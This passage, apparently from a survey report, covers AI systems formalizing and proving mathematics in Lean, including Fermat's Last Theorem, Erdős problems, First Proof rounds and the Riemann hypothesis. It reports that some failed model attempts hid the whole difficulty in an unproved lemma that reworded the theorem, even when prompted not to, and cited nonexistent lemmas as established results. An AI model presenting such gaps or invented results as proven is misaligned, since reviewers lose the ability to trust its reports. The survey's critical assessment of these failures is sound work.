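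Textbook exercises in applied mathematics pose another problem because their meaning often depends on definitions and assumptions from earlier in the chapter. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovered this context for 778 exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics and turned them into 1,000 Lean theorems. Language models did much of the translation and checked whether the statements kept their meaning, so these statements are more likely to contain mistakes than those in AutoformBench.

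In prose, models answered between 70% and 84% of the exercises correctly in one attempt. In Lean, the best score without feedback was 20%, even with 32 attempts. GPT-5.4 improved from 12% to 44% when it could use Lean's error messages and other tools, though it also used more tokens. Models often had an argument but couldn't connect it to the facts available in Mathlib, so the gap between prose and Lean isn't evidence that they failed to understand the exercises.

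More elaborate systems did better. Given eight hours per exercise, M2F solved 143 of a sample of 200 and Aristotle solved 125. Long and colleagues found problems with Mathlib or missing theory in about half of both systems' failures, and problems with planning or finishing a long proof in more than two thirds. Many failures had both kinds of problem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, but the known proof uses far more advanced objects. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive integers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5. This solution would give an unusual curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved enough about such curves to connect this one to a function called a modular form. Ken Ribet proved that this connection would require a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there can be no solution.

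Mathlib lacked much of the theory behind this argument, including modular curves and their Jacobians. None of these objects appears in the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line. If Claude had defined modular curves wrongly, it might have been unable to finish, but an accepted proof would still prove the theorem. By contrast, a reader of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups has to trust thousands of lines of definitions.

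According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents finished the proof in 11 days, running on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports a total output of about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

*Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, attributes the failure of the first attempts to agents losing track of which results depended on which and duplicating each other's work. Claude eventually used the lab's platform, also called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements. As with a proof sketch, one agent can prove that A follows from B and C while others work on B and C. Lean then loads only the statements of B and C, not their proofs, which saves time and memory. Each statement also has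 a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents what to work on first. They wrote no other mathematics or Lean during the run, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. But Claude drew on a good deal of earlier human work, following a published 1995 account of Wiles's proof and adapting 106 files from two existing Lean projects. Kevin Buzzard points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization by people covers the smaller odd primes.

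A false intermediate statement could delay all the work that depended on it, so other agents usually reviewed each new statement before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews caught several false statements but missed others. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, Claude rechecked a lemma it had approved and found it was false. The mistake was to assume that two maps must be the same if they agree after multiplication by r. This is true of ordinary numbers when r isn't zero, but on a 12-hour clock, twice 1 and twice 7 are both 2.

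### Checking the finished proof

After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the work still had to be checked as a whole, because the platform checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements used in it are true. If the proof of statement A used statement B and the proof of B used A, both proofs would pass, but neither statement would be established.

The team recompiled all 29,511 pieces outside the platform. The next day it built everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular dependencies because a Lean proof can use only theorems that Lean has already accepted. The build would also have failed if the final theorem had depended on an unfinished proof or an unusual axiom. Comparator and a second kernel then accepted the result.

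Buzzard compiled the proof himself and ran Comparator on it, and it passed. Even on the machine Anthropic lent him, this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, because he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. But he considers it important because it shows that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of mathematical literature in days.

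### A finished proof is not yet a library

A library such as Mathlib needs general theorems, each proved once and written so that other people can use them. About two weeks after the run, Claude wrote an assessment of why its proof falls short of this standard, and Anthropic published parts of that assessment.

The proof is hard to read. Anthropic released it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Software generated many of the lemma names. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 8,312 files and a median of 186 lines in Mathlib.

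Many of its results are also too narrow to reuse. Claude proved the theorems of Ribet and others only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and someone working on a different problem might need the general versions. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Dividing the work into separate pieces let many agents work at once but probably also caused much of this repetition.

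Maintenance also takes a lot of work because Lean and Mathlib change often. One upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required changes to 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. A complete build takes almost six hours on 96 cores.

Anthropic didn't say in its announcement what the run cost. Buzzard, whose own project on Fermat's Last Theorem received £1 million for five years, wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic researchers took three days and used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

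AutoformBench doesn't measure whether a model can build a good library. Each task starts from the same version of Mathlib, so a theory a model builds for one task can't help with the next. A solution with well-chosen general definitions scores the same as one that nobody could reuse. Arnal and colleagues suggest next testing whether agents can recognize that several theorems need the same missing theory and build it once for all of them.

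Buzzard's project is continuing because Anthropic's proof doesn't meet all of the project's aims. He is adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and preparing a document that will let people explore a newer proof of the theorem. Claude suggested that people could use its files as a reference for similar contributions instead of copying them. According to Claude, Mathlib had more than 2,600 open proposals for changes in mid-2026, and contributors must understand all the AI-written material they submit.

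## What do AI proofs of research problems add to the benchmark evidence?

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. No benchmark of known theorems could have shown this ability. But only a few studies of such proofs also report how many problems the system failed to solve.

### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom maintains an online list of more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus the 353 open problems on the list that already had Lean statements. It proved nine (2.5%), two of which were variants of the listed problem. Experts confirmed that each of the nine Lean statements matched its original.

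Problem 125 had been open since 1996. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, as N grows, the share of numbers up to N that are sums of one number from A and one from B stays above some positive level. Up to N there are roughly N^0.63 numbers in A and N^0.5 in B, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to cover every number up to N, but the count doesn't settle the question because different pairs can have the same sum.

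The answer is no, because powers of 3 sometimes fall close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. AlphaProof Nexus's proof combines gaps like this with an induction to show that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero. The Lean file left the answer blank, so the system had to choose yes or no and then prove it. It first solved a version with a different meaning of "density", then solved the intended version after people corrected the statement.

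Failed attempts often looked closer to success than they were. In the sample that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined, the best attempts frequently left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that reworded the theorem, even when the model was prompted not to do this. Others relied on nonexistent lemmas that the model described as established results.

The system also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. It proved 44 conjectures that people confirmed were new and correctly translated. That is 9%, but nobody knows how many of the other 448 were mistranslated, so the rate on correctly translated conjectures could be higher.

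Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, for instance, the total would have been $105,900, or almost $11,800 per solved problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler agent, in which separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Lean and used the error messages to revise it. This agent solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of them, including problem 125, but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. They did not run the simple agent on the 344 problems that the full system had failed to solve, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have solved any of those. Neither AlphaProof without a general language model nor simple agents built on smaller models solved any of the nine.

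### Is an open problem really open?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on the list roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none.

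Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different ability from proving a theorem. Lean can't show which one a model used, because its kernel checks that a proof is valid but not that it is new.

Partial progress also makes results hard to count. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent's work on Erdős problem 539. Take n different positive integers and, for every ordered pair a and b, divide a by the greatest common divisor of a and b. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of different results. For example, the numbers 6, 10 and 15 give the four results 1, 2, 3 and 5.

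There must always be at least √n results. When a/b is written in lowest terms, its numerator and denominator are both results, so for a fixed b, each a gives a different pair of results. If there are r results, there are only r² pairs, so r² is at least n. The best published construction had about n^(2/3) results. ProofCouncil found one with an exponent that approaches 1/2, the exponent in the lower bound. Human experts verified the proof, and GPT-5.5 formalized its main ingredients in Lean. The exact growth rate is still unknown, so the problem remains listed as open, and a count of solved problems would not include this result.

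### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, addresses the novelty question by using problems that people have solved but not published. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that the problems arose naturally in the contributors' own research. When the second batch's results came out in June, *Nature* described that round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

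First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems in the third round, held in October 2026. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and one attempt at each of ten problems. Every problem had a human proof of at most 12 pages. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work).

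The scoring now deducts points for wrong answers. Suppose, to simplify, that a correct proof earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and a blank scores zero. A system that submits a proof with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average, so it should submit only when it estimates the chance at above 50%. Without the penalty, it should always submit something. The new rule therefore also tests whether a system can judge its own proofs. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered.

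| System | Correct in June | Correct in October | Total cost in June | Total cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | 9 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 | $117 | $36 |

ProofCouncil combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the October entry in the second row is GPT-6 Astra by itself. The two extra correct answers cost about $926 each. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a system with a 50% chance on each would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. The problems also changed between rounds, so some of the improvement could be luck.

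Many of the correct proofs were poorly written. According to First Proof (2026), a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average mark for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten had adequate citations. Harvard FAS reports that referees in the June round noticed some answers had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail at the most difficult points. The failed Lean attempts on Erdős problems had a similar weakness, although Lean marks such gaps automatically, while referees have to notice them.

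Every First Proof submission from a system built on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors. Yet Kimi K3 had proved 165 of the 341 textbook theorems in AutoformBench, more than Claude Sonnet 5 did. A good score on formal benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee even one correct proof of a research problem. One possible reason for the gap is that the model could use Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes on AutoformBench. Another is that the textbook theorems were public, while the First Proof solutions were not.

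### OpenAI's October collection

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and prove special cases of another 27%. So the model produced a result for about 9% of the problems it tried and a full solution for about 6%.

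Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts used as much on average, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for every problem with a result.

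Within days, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI has added more since, though the Lean code for some papers omits the main theorem. Human readers have to check the rest. Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. But because these errors surfaced so quickly, there are probably more, at least among the results without a Lean proof.

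The results are not all independent either. One 62-page paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions instead of integers. An equation can have solutions in fractions but none in integers, as x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 does. The usual plan for extending Matiyasevich's theorem to fractions was to find an equation that picks out the integers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The new proof takes a different route that relies on two other papers in the collection. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed those two papers, and a serious error in either would affect every paper that uses it.

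### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, with a version in Lean. A unique game is a system of equations in which each equation links two unknowns and the value of one determines the value of the other. One such equation is x − y = 3 on a 12-hour clock. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find by choosing a value for one unknown, following the equations to the others, and starting again with a different value if two equations clash.

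In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard if even a few equations have to fail. Under his conjecture, for any small fraction, such as 1%, and a clock with enough hours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more than 1%.

The conjecture has consequences for many practical-looking problems. One is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

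### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, control how evenly the primes are spread. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

OpenAI's collection contained a large step towards this, a 199-page paper, with a Lean proof, showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they could lie. The result implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly √x. For x = 10¹⁶, the two bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, and the number of primes is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

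Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the full proof by working with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account, in which the work began in an easier setting and Alpöge then steered it to another where combining two ideas seemed possible. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The day after the release, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several Lean checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof.

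People still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out. This is much easier than for the classification of finite simple groups, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is essentially this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
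```

In words, if s is a zero of the function and is not 1 or a negative even integer, then its real part is 1/2. Excluding 1 is a precaution, because the function is undefined there but Lean still assigns it a value.

Nobody can yet follow the mathematical argument in the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a prose version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but have so far learned little about why. Aaronson expects that people could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers once they understood them, and the same is presumably true of this proof.

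### What one success shows

One proof of a famous theorem is enough to show that a person working with an AI system can prove a theorem of that difficulty, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. But the proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much they cost, or whether the same method would work on the next problem.

A rare success becomes likely with enough attempts. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one. If it did, its developers would announce the proof, and the announcement would look the same as one from a system that solved half the problems it tried.

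Published success rates have a different weakness, because they depend heavily on who chose the problems.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's October collection, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
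| First Proof, ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The First Proof problems all had short proofs that a person had already found. Some of the Erdős problems may have no short proof, and some of the conjectures may be unprovable as stated. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and its model seems unlikely to have become worse. The systems in the table also differ in age and budget, so none of these rates is a safe prediction for a new problem.

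### Which problems have fallen

Another approach is to count how many problems on a list of important ones have been solved, whether by people or AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

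This shows that the famous proofs of the autumn were not isolated. It is not a success rate for any system, because nobody knows how many attempts AI companies made on the 100 problems. Ranking the list by mentions also favours well-known problems, which probably attracted the most effort from the companies, so the share among obscure problems could be quite different.

Neither the list nor OpenAI's collection supports the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the list's 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. They make up 21% of OpenAI's collection, though the two counts overlap because some of OpenAI's results are on the list. The idea seemed plausible in May 2026, when one of the year's first big AI results was a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about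 distances between points. A counterexample is also a witness, so a system can search for it and check it.

### Which claims about limits no longer hold

The First Proof results and the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis show that models can do more than retrieve published mathematics, which was a reasonable doubt after the episode with the ten Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom himself called a set of ten OpenAI results from August 2026 "big news".

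Some of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models only recombine known techniques. The paper on zeros with real part above 7/8 presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a trick from Sauer's own papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative, and adds that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. If recombination is a limit, it also applies to much human research, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that models can sometimes go beyond it.

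In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that most Erdős problems were out of reach for their agents, let alone problems that need extensive new theory. That was a fair description of those agents, but six months later it no longer described the limits of AI in general. By then Alpöge and Claude had a formal proof longer than the 13 million lines Claude needed for Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI systems also no longer always need a mathematician to steer them towards a new result. For OpenAI's collection, people chose the problems and, in most cases, wrote just one prompt. By contrast, Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, and Grechuk and Go had to explain their method to GPT-6 Astra Pro before it could solve most of their equations.
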